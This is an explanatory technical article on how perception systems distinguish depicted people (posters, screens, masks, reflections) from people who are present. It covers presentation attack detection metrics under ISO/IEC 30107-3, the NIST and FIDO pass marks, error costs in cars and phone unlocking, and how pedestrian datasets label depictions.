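# Teaching perception systems to tell depicted people from people who are present

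## What counts as a depicted person, and why one image may not settle it

A camera above a shopping street records several kinds of human figure in one frame. A pedestrian waits at the kerb. Behind her, a bus passes with film actors pictured on its side, as tall as she is. The shop window beyond shows a mannequin, a customer browsing inside, and the reflection of a cyclist who is outside the frame. Programs that find people in images run in cars, phones, border gates and traffic cameras, and most of them need to distinguish the people who are there from the other figures. The pedestrian and the customer are present persons because they were physically in front of the camera when it took the image. The actors are depicted persons, who appear only because a picture, screen, projection or figure of them is in view. The mannequin and the reflection are harder to classify.

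Two groups of engineers have worked on this problem, mostly separately. Those who build face recognition systems want to prevent fraud by people who hold photographs up to cameras, and they call their solution presentation attack detection (PAD). Those who build pedestrian detectors for cars want to reduce detection errors. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, ran a detector on street images from 31 European cities, sorted its mistakes by cause, and found that clothes, depictions and reflections were main sources of confusion with real pedestrians. John McDermid, a software expert at York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, has described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for a life-size film advertisement on a bus. This account is second-hand, relayed from British newspapers in Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at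 a Bus Ad*. Despite the headline, McDermid did not name the operator or say when it happened.

### Presence, liveness and identity

People who ask whether a figure is "real" may be asking whether someone is there, whether the image shows that person live rather than last week, or whether the face is the person's own. Even in ordinary cases, the answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

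| Case | Is someone there? | Does the image show them live? | Is the face their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | No | No | Yes |
| Recorded video on a screen | No | No | Yes |
| Live video call on a screen | No, the caller is elsewhere | Yes | Yes, unless software alters it |
| Mirror reflection | Yes, but not where the image puts them | Yes | Yes |
| Mannequin | No | No | There is no person for it to belong to |
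| Person in a silicone mask | Yes | Yes | No |
| Injected deepfake | No | Only if a performer drives it in real time | No |

Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their bodies and behaviour, uses the word "liveness" in a way that blurs the distinction between the first two columns. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), the international standard for the field, defines liveness as the state of being alive, but defines liveness *detection* as determining whether a sample comes from a "living subject present at the point of capture". A woman on a video call is alive, and the screen shows her in real time. If someone points her phone at that screen, it should still stay locked, because she is not at the point of capture.

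When someone wears a mask that copies a man's face, the wearer is a present person and the man is a depicted one. Given the same image, a car would be right to report a pedestrian, but a door lock would be wrong to open for the man on the mask.

A deepfake (a synthetic video of someone's face) can reach a face check in two ways. If the attacker plays it on a tablet in front of the lens, it is a presentation attack like any other replayed video. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the video directly into the software, so no object appears in front of the lens. The ISO/IEC standard covers only what happens in front of a properly working sensor, so it excludes injection attacks.

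Reflections cause the most disagreement. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) had annotators mark reflections in street images as "fake humans", along with posters, statues and mannequins. This is a sensible shortcut for a car, since nobody is standing where the reflection appears, but a reflected cyclist exists and may be about to ride into the frame. Discarding reflections is also wrong when counting the people in a room if one of them is visible only in a mirror.

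Current AI models handle this badly. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 multimodal models (language models that also take images) on 4,595 counting questions about 546 photographs of scenes with mirrors and glass. Each group of questions covered one target, such as the cats in one photograph, and tested whether a model could tell how many times the target appears, how many there physically are, and which appearances belong to the same one. The best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.36 per cent of groups, while five human participants averaged about 96 per cent. The measure is harsh, since one wrong answer fails a group of about seven questions, and the targets include furniture and animals as well as people. Still, the models counted appearances considerably better than they counted physical things, and a person on a poster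 adds an appearance without adding a physical person.

### Why the pixels can be the same

A camera flattens the scene. In the pinhole model, the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres away appears in the image at position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number does not change this position. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and 20 metres away fills 87.5 pixels from head to foot. A cardboard cut-out half her height at 10 metres fills the same number of pixels, as does a life-size advertisement at 20 metres.

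Size therefore cannot show whether a person is depicted or present. Colour and shading cannot either if the picture is good enough, because each pixel records only the light that arrives along one line of sight. If a picture sends the lens the same light as the person would, the two images are identical, and a program that receives nothing else must give the same answer for both, however much training it has had. No real poster is that good, but the difference shrinks as the print improves, the figure recedes and the camera gets worse, and eventually it falls below the sensor's noise.

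Bayes' rule shows what is left to go on at that point:

odds of presence after seeing the figure = odds beforehand × (probability of these pixels from a person ÷ probability of these pixels from a picture)

When a picture can imitate a person well, the fraction in brackets is close to 1, so the figure's own pixels barely change the odds. Any evidence that changes them substantially has to come from outside the figure.

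The surroundings are the easiest thing to check. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) points out that a pedestrian should be standing on the ground, whereas the actors on the bus are standing on a panel above its wheels. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) showed how much such context can matter to programs that estimate depth from one photograph. They collected 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and billboards that look three-dimensional, and cut four tight crops from each. In their leading example, Depth Anything V2 correctly reads a stretch of patterned road as flat when given the whole scene, but reports solid obstacles when given only the patch of road. All six programs they tried produced structure that was not there. On their score for this phantom structure, the illusions reached about 861, compared with 54 for copies edited to remove the illusion. The study concerns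 depth rather than people, but it is relevant to the common design in which a system cuts out a box around each figure before judging it. Doing so discards the evidence that would have identified the poster.

Visible features of the medium can also reveal a depiction. Paper has an edge and a sheen, printed ink has dots, and a screen has a pixel grid that can interfere with the camera's own. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition with a nineteenth-century illusion, describes face recognition and vehicle perception as sharing a "depth-collapsed" flaw, and argues that undefended sensors become easier to deceive as their resolution rises. The claim about resolution is probably too strong as a general rule, because a sharper sensor also picks up the dots in printed ink.

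Measuring depth can reduce this ambiguity. With two cameras side by side, a program can compute distance from how far each point shifts between the two images. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested one-image and two-camera programs on 617 real frames of painted surfaces, printed pictures and replayed video. Depth Anything V2, working from one image, misjudged that shift by more than five pixels on 30.57 per cent of the image, compared with 2.97 per cent for the two-camera program RAFT-Stereo. RAFT-Stereo does much worse on transparent surfaces such as glass. On a separate collection, its figure was 47.46 per cent for transparent regions and 8.63 per cent elsewhere. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has a similar weakness. *MirrorGuard* (2026) studies attacks that use mirrors to make a car's lidar register a vehicle that does not exist.

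Video helps because a person in a printed image never changes posture, and a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next. A face check can also require the user to turn their head, which a photograph cannot do and a recording can do only by chance. A person on a live video call, or a deepfake driven by a performer, can comply. With an injected deepfake, there may be no paper, screen or glare to find, so the useful evidence is whether the image came from the camera at all.

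Not every error comes from the geometry, though. Any passer-by could have classified the bus advertisement correctly from a single photograph. Ben Nassi, then a doctoral student, gave a simpler explanation in ITS International's *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study*, saying that object detectors match visual features and "were not trained to distinguish between real and fake objects". His group had shown false road signs for 125 milliseconds inside advertisements on digital billboards. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, this made a Tesla on autopilot stop in the middle of a road. Better labels and training can fix a detector that was never trained to make this distinction, but they cannot recover information that the image does not contain. Much of the practical work is finding out which of these two problems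 caused a given error.

### Three settings

Some cameras record whole scenes from a car, a robot or a pole above a junction. Few of the depictions they capture are meant to fool a detector, because advertisers design posters for passers-by. Billboard attacks like Nassi's are the exception. Figures are often small and far away, so their pixels are less informative, but the camera captures plenty of context.

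A face check that unlocks a phone or opens a bank account is nearly the reverse, with one face close up, little around it, and possibly someone trying to deceive the system. ISO/IEC distinguish impostors, who want to be recognised as somebody else, from concealers, who want to avoid recognition. They define an honest or "bona fide" presentation by what the person intends, but add that presentation attack detection (PAD) "cannot infer" that intent. An honest user who holds the phone badly may therefore look like an attacker.

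Screen agents are AI systems that read screenshots and act by clicking and typing. Everyone they see is depicted, whether in a profile photograph, an advertisement or a video call. The table's presence column is therefore always the same for them, but the other two columns still have to be determined. The person in a video call may be live or recorded, and the face may or may not be their own.

### Two errors and what they cost

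A detector normally gives each figure a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system reports a person as present. A false alarm is a report of a person who is not there, and a miss is a failure to report one who is. Braun and colleagues measure misses as the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to find, and false alarms as the average number per image. Lowering the threshold finds more pedestrians but also reports more posters as people, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

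"False positive" can refer to opposite mistakes. In pedestrian detection, it is a poster that the system takes for a person. In the ISO/IEC standard, it is an honest user whom the system takes for an attack. Two other terms mean the same thing in any setting. A depicted-as-present error counts a depicted person as present, and a present-as-depicted error counts a present person as a depiction. Face-check testers measure their versions of these errors as APCER and BPCER, respectively.

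The threshold for calling a figure present should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability the system assigns to someone being there, D the harm from treating a depicted person as present, and M the harm from treating a present person as depicted. The expected harm is (1 − p) × D if the system calls the figure present and p × M if it calls it a depiction, so it should call the figure present whenever p is greater than D / (D + M). If missing a person is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if the ratio is reversed, it is 99 per cent. Detector scores are often not true probabilities, so engineers tend to set thresholds from measured error rates, but the same reasoning applies.

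In braking, mistaking a person who is present for a depicted one is the worse error, because it can kill someone. Even so, carmakers may not always make avoiding it their first priority. Braun and colleagues wrote that driver assistance could be acceptable if it found about 90 per cent of pedestrians, provided it raised essentially no false alarms, because a human driver was still watching the road. That reasoning does not apply to a car without a driver.

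Needless stops can also cause crashes. CarExpert's *active safety system mistakes billboard for reality and this is the result* describes a Li Auto L9 in China that braked on a freeway for two vans pictured on a billboard. The owner says another car then hit it from behind. In the *MirrorGuard* simulations, the car stopped for the phantom vehicle in every attack, and a following car with a 1.75-second reaction time hit it every time. When the paper's filter removed 98 to 99 per cent of the phantom laser returns, the following car never came closer than its normal 2-metre gap.

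Phone unlocking reverses which error is worse. A present-as-depicted error makes the owner try again or type a passcode, whereas a depicted-as-present error gives a thief access to the phone's contents. The less serious error still matters, because almost everyone who holds a phone up to their face is its owner, and people switch off a lock that keeps rejecting them.

When a system issues fines, mistaking a depicted person for one who is present is again the worse error, because it falls on somebody who was never at the scene. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, for example, a traffic camera mistook a face on a bus advertisement for a jaywalker. The opposite error costs the city one fine. The city can also have an officer check the image before it sends anything out, whereas a braking system cannot wait for a review.

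## Setting the error rates and designing the test

Once a team knows which mistake is worse, it has to measure how often its system makes each one. Engineers who test face checks have the most developed method, and they take most of it from Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO/IEC (2024) is the Czech national edition of the same text. The standard covers how a laboratory should attack a system, count the errors and report them. It contains no pass mark, so other bodies have set their own.

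### How a test runs

The laboratory first decides whether to test the PAD software alone, a capture device whose inner workings it cannot see, or a full system that also compares the face with a stored one. An attack has to get past more checks in a full system, so a mask that usually gets past the PAD software may still fail there. The laboratory must also state whether its attackers are impostors or concealers.

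The tester then chooses the attack species. A species is a class of attack objects made the same way but copying different people. Photographs of 15 faces printed by one printer on the same matt paper form one species, and glossy prints of the same faces form another. This choice probably affects the result more than any other step, and no list of species can be complete. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates would still not apply to a new material. A good result is therefore evidence only about the species tested.

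Two masks from the same mould can differ, so the laboratory makes several objects of each species and copies several people. ISO/IEC require it to report how many objects it made, the skill and time they took, whether it could make them consistently, and whether it changed the recipe. ISO/IEC also distinguish between the person whose face the object copies, the person who makes it and the person who presents it to the camera. In a full-system test of impostors, the presenter's own face must not be on file for that attempt, because the system might recognise it beneath the mask.

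The laboratory then presents the objects many times. ISO/IEC describe a two-phase procedure in which the tester tries every object, then extensively tests the ones that got through. If an object does badly in the second phase, the tester should still try to improve it or find a better way of holding it. Under the strictest version, any object that succeeds again in the second phase counts as a working attack. This procedure resembles what a determined attacker would do, but an error rate measured only on objects that got through the first phase describes the best objects of a species, and will tend to be higher than the rate for the whole species.

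Every test also needs honest users, because a system that rejected everybody would stop every attack. A vendor might define an honest presentation narrowly, for example by excluding anyone whose fingers are not perfectly clean. ISO/IEC warn against this, since PAD software may make most of its mistakes on people who only roughly follow the instructions. They recommend more honest presentations than are needed to meet the "Rule of 30", a rule of thumb in biometric testing that an error rate should be based on at least 30 observed errors. If a system rejects 2 per cent of honest users, collecting 30 errors takes about 1,500 presentations.

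Sometimes the system does not respond. The laboratory has to define a non-response in advance (ISO/IEC's example is that no image appears within five seconds) and report how often it happens, separately for each species of attack and for honest users. A non-response keeps an attacker out as a rejection would and reveals less about how the detection works, but for an honest user it is a failure. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, follows this logic in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), under which testers record a false rejection if the camera never captures an honest user and no error if it never captures an attack.

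### What the laboratory calculates

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. For one species, it is:

APCER = 1 − (attacks classified as attacks ÷ all attack presentations of that species)

This is the share of attacks that the software took for honest users. The rate for honest users, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is:

BPCER = honest presentations classified as attacks ÷ all honest presentations

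A test with ten species produces ten APCERs. For a single security figure, ISO/IEC take the highest APCER among the species that an attacker of a given strength, or "attack potential", could use. Attack potential depends on things like time, expertise, equipment and access to the product. The highest rate matters because an attacker would normally choose the object most likely to work. An attacker who picked at random, or whatever was easiest to make, would succeed less often.

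APCER and BPCER measure only the PAD software. To fool a full system, an attack also has to look enough like the right person. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of one species' attacks that the whole system accepts. A vendor can lower the IAPAR by making the face matcher stricter, so the rate is easy to manipulate on its own. In an ISO/IEC example, a very strict matcher has an IAPAR of 0 per cent but rejects 65 per cent of honest users. A more usable setting rejects 1 per cent of honest users but accepts 41 per cent of attacks.

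The 2023 edition added a measure meant to expose this, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). At a given matcher threshold, it is:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of honest attempts that the whole system rejects for any reason. The strict setting has a RIAPAR of 65 per cent and the usable one 42 per cent. With a better threshold, the ISO/IEC example reaches an IAPAR of 3 per cent and an FRR of 4 per cent, which add up to a RIAPAR of 7 per cent.

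An invented example from ID R&D, a company that sells PAD software, shows how the PAD software and the face matcher each contribute to a system's error rates. In it, 10,000 honest users and 1,000 attackers try a system. The PAD software rejects 420 honest users and lets through 4 attacks. The face matcher then rejects another 5 honest users and 1 of the 4 attacks. The FRR is 425 in 10,000, or 4.25 per cent, the IAPAR is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 per cent, and the RIAPAR is their sum, 4.55 per cent. Nearly all of that total comes from honest users whom the PAD software mistook for attackers. The numbers favour the company's argument that its kind of PAD, which requires no action from the user, will score better. The company also treats all 1,000 attacks as one group, whereas ISO/IEC define IAPAR for one species at a time.

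ISO/IEC require RIAPAR only when a laboratory tests a full verification system against impostors, so a vendor that submits its PAD software alone can obtain a report without it. RIAPAR also weights a percentage point of accepted attacks the same as a percentage point of rejected customers, although a bank and a gym would value them very differently. The sum is useful for catching a vendor that has achieved a low IAPAR by rejecting many customers, but it is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

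### Averages and the worst species

Suppose a laboratory attacks a face check 150 times with each of three species, and the PAD software makes these errors:

| Species | Attempts | Accepted as honest | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 150 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| Replayed videos | 150 | 3 | 2 per cent |
| Masks | 150 | 30 | 20 per cent |
| All attacks pooled | 450 | 33 | 7.3 per cent |

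The pooled rate of 7.3 per cent is not representative of any of the three species. It understates the failure rate for masks, which is one in five.

The pooled rate also depends on what else the laboratory tested. If it had added 11 easy species and the software had stopped every attempt that used them, the pooled rate would have been 33 successes in 2,100 attempts, or 1.6 per cent. The software would be no better, and the masks would still get through 20 per cent of the time.

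Many research papers also average APCER and BPCER into a single figure, the ACER, but they differ over which APCER they use. If this system rejects 2 per cent of honest users, its ACER is 4.7 per cent with the pooled APCER and 11 per cent with the APCER for the worst species. A 4.7 in one paper and an 11 in another could therefore come from identical systems.

The average also hides the balance between the two errors. An ACER of 5 per cent can describe a system that admits one attack in ten and never rejects an honest user, or one that stops every attack and rejects one honest user in ten. ISO/IEC write that reporting an aggregate of APCER and BPCER, such as their average, "is not conformant with this document".

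Researchers keep using ACER mainly because older papers reported it, and a new method needs a single number to rank it against them. It also has an easy reference point, since guessing gives 50 per cent. ISO/IEC offer a better single number, the BPCER at a fixed APCER. Their BPCER20 is the share of honest users rejected when the threshold lets through 5 per cent (1 in 20) of attacks from the most successful species. To report it, the vendor in the example would have to raise the threshold until only 5 per cent of masks got through, and the BPCER would probably rise well above 2 per cent.

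ISO/IEC forbid adding APCER to BPCER but require the sum of IAPAR and FRR. The practical difference is that a full-system report must also give the IAPAR for each species and the FRR, so a reader can always see the two rates separately.

The worst species is not always the right basis for a decision, though. ISO/IEC compare two systems that each face ten species. System 1 detects 90 per cent of attacks overall, because it always catches nine species and always misses the tenth. System 2 catches 85 per cent of every species. System 1 is worse in a security analysis, since anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in at will, but it is better if the operator can keep attackers from using that species. A guard beside the camera, for instance, would notice somebody in a rubber mask but might miss a thin film over a fingertip. The operator can make this judgement only if the report gives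 results for each species separately.

### What a clean result proves

The software in the example stopped all 150 printed photographs, but its true error rate for prints need not be zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n attempts is:

(1 − p)^n

A system that lets through 2 per cent of prints has a 0.98^150, or about 4.8 per cent, chance of making no errors in 150 attempts. Zero errors in 150 attempts therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 2 per cent. The Rule of 3 approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

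The other two results are also uncertain. At the same confidence level, three replays in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. For the masks, the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 27 per cent.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but they usually aren't. If the laboratory made five masks and presented each one 30 times, the 30 successes might all have come from one mask that worked every time. That would mean that most masks fail and one recipe or face is dangerous, which is a different finding from 30 successes spread evenly over the five masks. Likewise, 150 failed attempts with a single bad print are weak evidence about prints in general. ISO/IEC note that the uncertainty depends on the numbers of objects and people, so the report has to break the counts down by source and test subject as well as by species.

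The choice of confidence level can decide whether a system passes. The FIDO Alliance uses 80 per cent when it judges how often a system rejects honest users, which changes the 3 in the Rule of 3 to 1.61. Its smaller tests have 25 people. If the system rejects none of them, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 1.61 ÷ 25, or 6.4 per cent, which is within the limit of 7 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the same result would give a bound of about 11 per cent, and the system would fail.

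Showing that an attack works takes far fewer attempts than showing that a system is secure, so security evaluators do more than measure error rates. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, an evaluator first measures error rates and then tries to break the product. ISO/IEC describe a case where a product passes the first stage, but the evaluator then builds a "golden fake" that gets through reliably, and the product fails however good its average was. A separate standard, ISO/IEC (2020), covers this kind of presentation attack detection (PAD) testing and has clauses on pass criteria, minimum test sizes and maximum error rates.

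### Who sets the pass marks

The standard's lack of pass marks has frustrated some of its users. NIST, the US government's standards institute, cited the 2017 edition in a draft. In comments on that draft, the Biometrics Security iTC, a group that develops security requirements for biometric products, objected that the edition mainly defined metrics and offered little guidance on how to carry out the tests.

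NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to services that deal with US federal agencies. The volume on identity proofing, the step where somebody opens an account and proves who they are, requires services that collect faces or other biometrics remotely to keep their IAPAR below 7 per cent. The test must conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023. For later logins, the companion volume requires PAD for face recognition but only recommends the 7 per cent limit and the ISO/IEC test method.

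That recommendation is stricter than an earlier draft on the error rate but looser on the test method. The draft, as quoted in comments to NIST by FaceTec, a vendor of face-checking software, recommended PAD with an IAPAR below 15 per cent and made the ISO/IEC method compulsory. FaceTec asked NIST to require an IAPAR of zero. No laboratory could confirm that a product met that limit, because even thousands of attempts without an error leave room for a small error rate.

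FIDO certifies two kinds of product, testing each against 14 types of attack. Six are from FIDO's easiest level and eight from the next, and both levels have included deepfake videos since 2023. The vendor sets the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it fixed throughout the test.

| Who sets the limit | Use | Attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Proving identity remotely | Below 7 per cent, compulsory | 1 per cent or less, face matcher only |
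| NIST | Logging in | Below 7 per cent, recommended | Below 5 per cent, face matcher only, recommended |
| FIDO Alliance | Matching a selfie to an identity document | At most 7 per cent of each species and below 4 per cent of all attacks | Below 5 or 7 per cent, depending on level and type of document image |
| FIDO Alliance | Biometric part of a login device | At most 7 or 15 per cent of each species, depending on level | Below 5 or 7 per cent, depending on level |

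NIST's requirements have a gap that the last column doesn't show. They limit how often the face matcher can fail to recognise honest users, but not how often the PAD software can reject them. In ID R&D's illustration, the PAD software rejected 84 times as many honest users as the face matcher failed to recognise. FIDO's limits apply to the whole system, so they include both.

FIDO's rule for selfies sensibly limits the pooled rate as well as the rate for each species. A product that let through 6 per cent of the attacks in every species would meet the species limit but fail the pooled one. The product in the earlier example, which let through 20 per cent of mask attacks, would fail the species limit however many easy attacks the laboratory added.

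Vendors have to aim well below these limits, and the FIDO Alliance says it expects them to. Suppose a product truly lets through 4 per cent of attacks from every species, and a laboratory makes 150 independent attempts with each of 14 species. By chance alone, at least one species would come out above 7 per cent in about 43 per cent of such tests. FIDO's limits have become much stricter. A 2018 draft allowed up to 20 per cent for most species and 50 per cent for the rest. In 2020 FIDO changed the limit to 7 per cent, and a year later it added the 15 per cent level.

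Even a 7 per cent limit may seem high, and the risk depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, the attacker would get in within five tries about 30 per cent of the time, and within ten tries about 52 per cent. Real tries are not independent, since a mask that failed four times will probably fail a fifth. FIDO allow five attempts in identity verification. For logins, NIST allow five consecutive failures before a delay, or ten if the system has PAD that meets the guidelines. NIST also permit biometrics at login only in combination with a physical device, so the attacker has to steal that too. In remote identity proofing the attacker uses their own phone, which is a good reason for making the 7 per cent limit compulsory there.

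Phone makers and private laboratories have further schemes. Google sorts the biometric sensors in Android phones into three classes, partly by how often they accept a spoof. Part 4 of ISO/IEC 30107 adapts the test method to mobile devices and gives some numerical values as best practice. Vendors often advertise "Level 1" or "Level 2" compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out that the standard has no levels. The levels come from the laboratory iBeta's testing programme. According to ID R&D, iBeta's Level 1 covers photos and videos, and Level 2 includes three-dimensional masks. ID R&D's product passed Level 2 without accepting an impostor or rejecting a genuine user. The company does not give the number of attempts alongside this result, so a buyer cannot work out how low the true error rates must be.

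### What the standard does not cover

Like Part 1, Part 3 leaves out injection attacks. The standard also excludes assessment of overall system security, so it does not cover an attacker who bribes an employee or resets the victim's password. Certification bodies have begun to deal with injection separately. FIDO's 2025 rules for identity verification asked vendors only to document their protections. According to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, FIDO has since added injection requirements to its certification of login devices, while an ISO/IEC standard is almost two years from maturity.

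The standard also has no metric for how often accidental depictions cause errors, as when a customer takes a selfie in front of a film poster and the software checks the film star's face instead. This is not a presentation attack, which by definition is meant to interfere with the system. A laboratory could include such sessions among its honest presentations, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

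### Applying the method to street cameras

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover street cameras, and applying it to them is an analogy that does not appear in the standard. Most of the analogy holds, because reporting each species separately is useful whether or not anyone is trying to fool the system. For a street camera, the species could be posters in shop windows, full-length figures on buses, faces on video screens, mannequins and prints on clothing. Each can fool a detector for its own reasons, and a team that knows its system fails mostly on figures on buses knows to collect more images of them.

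The rule of taking the worst species transfers less well. It assumes an attacker who chooses the most effective object, and advertisers do not choose posters to confuse detectors. For a fleet of cars that drives all over a city, the expected number of errors depends on how common each kind of depiction is. Suppose a detector reports a present person for 1 per cent of shop posters and 20 per cent of bus advertisements, and shop posters make up 95 per cent of the depictions it encounters. Its overall error rate is then about 2 per cent, which is a fair estimate for the fleet. However, a camera fixed above a bus stop mostly records bus advertisements, so its error rate will be close to 20 per cent. An operator can calculate both figures from the separate rates, but not from the pooled rate.

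Reporting both error rates at one fixed threshold matters as much for street cameras as for face checks. Otherwise a vendor could quote the depicted-as-present rate at a strict threshold and the present-as-depicted rate at a lenient one, and both would look excellent even though no camera could achieve them together. If a camera uses different settings at night, each setting needs its own pair of rates. FIDO requires the same of face checks that switch to infrared in the dark.

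Independence is a bigger problem on streets than in the laboratory. A camera that films one billboard for an hour records thousands of frames of a single depiction, which the system will probably classify the same way nearly every time. A test should therefore count separate depictions, preferably seen in different places, in different weather and at different distances. By the Rule of 3, an operator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the system mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000 depictions for people who are present needs to test about 30,000 separate depictions with no errors. Few public collections of street images contain close to that many, so for rare errors a team will usually have to rely on human review or a second source of evidence.

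When a pedestrian detector reports nothing, the result is correct if the object is a poster and a miss if it is a pedestrian. Street tests therefore have to count as misses both the pedestrians the detector failed to detect and those it detected but classified as pictures. Recording which error occurred is still useful, because the first calls for a better detector and the second for a better way of recognising depictions.

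The error rate also needs a denominator. Pedestrian researchers such as Braun and colleagues usually report false alarms per image, but that number rises when a camera passes more posters, even if the detector treats each poster the same way. A depicted-as-present rate instead divides by the number of depictions, including those the detector correctly ignored, so someone has to mark every depiction in the test images.

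## Labelling depicted people for systems that watch whole scenes

Marking every depiction is slow work, but the marks determine what a detector learns as well as making a test possible. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. The detector proposes many candidate boxes and gives each a probability of containing a person. The training software computes a penalty, called the loss, that grows as these probabilities depart from the annotators' labels, and adjusts the detector to reduce it. What the detector learns about film actors pictured on the side of a bus therefore depends on how the annotators labelled them.

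Annotators have three reasonable choices for depicted people. They can mark the depiction as an ignore region, which tells the software to skip that part of the image; leave it unmarked, which makes it background, like the road and the sky; or put depictions in their own class.

### What each label teaches

The usual loss for a candidate box is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. Suppose a partly trained detector gives one of the actors a 90 per cent probability of being a person:

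| Label | Loss | Effect of the next training step |
|---|---|---|
| Person (an annotator's mistake) | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 | Raises the person score slightly |
| Ignore region | 0 | None |
| Background | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 | Lowers the person score sharply |
| Depiction, if the detector gave this class 2 per cent | −ln 0.02 = 3.91 | Lowers the person score just as sharply and raises the depiction score |

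An ignore region makes sense where annotators cannot tell what they are looking at or cannot separate the people in a crowd, because any definite label would be partly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping such regions cut their detector's miss rate on Caltech, an older set of Los Angeles street video, from 12.70 to 11.37 per cent. But ignoring an obvious poster throws away a useful example.

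Whether posters are labelled as background or ignored in training also changes what the detector's score means. Suppose 1,000 small, blurred figures look the same to the detector, and 950 are people and 50 are posters. If the posters are background, the score with the lowest total loss is 0.95, the true proportion of people. If the posters are ignored, only the 950 people affect the loss, and the best score is 1. A system that issues fines and requires a 99 per cent probability would reject all 1,000 figures in the first case and accept all of them, including the 50 posters, in the second.

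Labelling depicted people as background teaches a detector not to report them as present, but it puts them in the same category as brick and sky, so the detector reports nothing there. A separate class for depictions makes the detector learn what they have in common and report where they are. An operator can then see whether the system missed a figure or classified it as a picture. However, annotators have to find and box every depiction.

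Most background is too easy to teach a detector much, so engineers look for hard negatives, the parts of the background that a detector mistakes for its target. Kozlov and Osokin (2018), in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, looked for them when building a driver-assistance system at Intel. They ran a trained detector over road images with no people in them and kept the frames where it detected something with a confidence above 0.3. Every such detection was wrong, so nobody had to draw any boxes. They then trained the detector for five more passes with these frames added. At a threshold that gave one false alarm per ten images, the share of pedestrians it missed fell from 24 to 14 per cent. Their first attempt reduced false alarms but made detection worse overall, so they had to halve the learning rate (the size of each adjustment).

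Their images mostly showed objects like poles and tree trunks, not posters. The method should suit posters too, since a street with advertisements and no pedestrians is easy to find at dawn. But the detector could learn to ignore anyone near an advertising panel, including a person waiting at a bus shelter, so the training set would also need plenty of people standing in front of advertisements.

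Labelling people as background makes a detector miss more of them. Braun and colleagues measured this effect with the log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed, averaged geometrically over nine thresholds from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. They deleted a random 25 per cent of the person boxes from their training data, so that the software could sample those people as background, and the miss rate rose from 9.4 to 11.7. Training on only 75 per cent of the data gave 10.0, so most of the increase came from teaching the detector that some people are background. For another detector, R-FCN, the miss rate rose from 12.1 to 15.1 when training included a step that seeks out the hardest examples, and from 12.2 to 13.9 without that step. An annotator who mistakes a present person for a poster therefore does more damage when training concentrates on the hardest background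 examples.

### The rules in the main image collections

| Collection | People in pictures | Reflections | Can a user later measure errors on pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Ignore region | Ignore region | Only mixed with statues, mannequins and reflections |
| Caltech, relabelled in 2016 | Ignore region | Not mentioned | No, crowds and unclear areas have the same label |
| EuroCity Persons | Separate class | Separate class | Yes, together with reflections |
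| Open Images | Ordinary class plus a "depiction" attribute | No attribute | Yes |
| COCO | No field for depictions | No field | No |

The rule in CityPersons affects scoring as well as training. A detection that matches an ignore region does not count as a mistake, so a detector that reports every poster as a person gets the same score as one that reports none. A good result on CityPersons is therefore not evidence that a detector can tell a poster from a person.

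COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs on which many detectors begin their training, records each object's class, its outline and whether it is a crowd. If an annotator outlined a newsreader on a television, the training software treats her as a person, and otherwise as background. The file doesn't show whether an annotator who left her out did so deliberately.

Open Images is Google's much larger collection, with 15.4 million boxes on 1.9 million images by its fourth version. It lets an annotator label the newsreader as a woman and then tick an attribute saying that this is a depiction. This is a variant of the separate class that keeps two questions apart, namely what the figure shows and whether it is physically there. A system trained this way can combine the answers:

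probability of a present person = probability of a person × (1 − probability that the person is a depiction)

If the detector gives a 95 per cent score for "person" and a 90 per cent score for "depiction", the score for a person who is present is 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.10). The detector can therefore learn "person" from every picture in the collection and still reject the newsreader.

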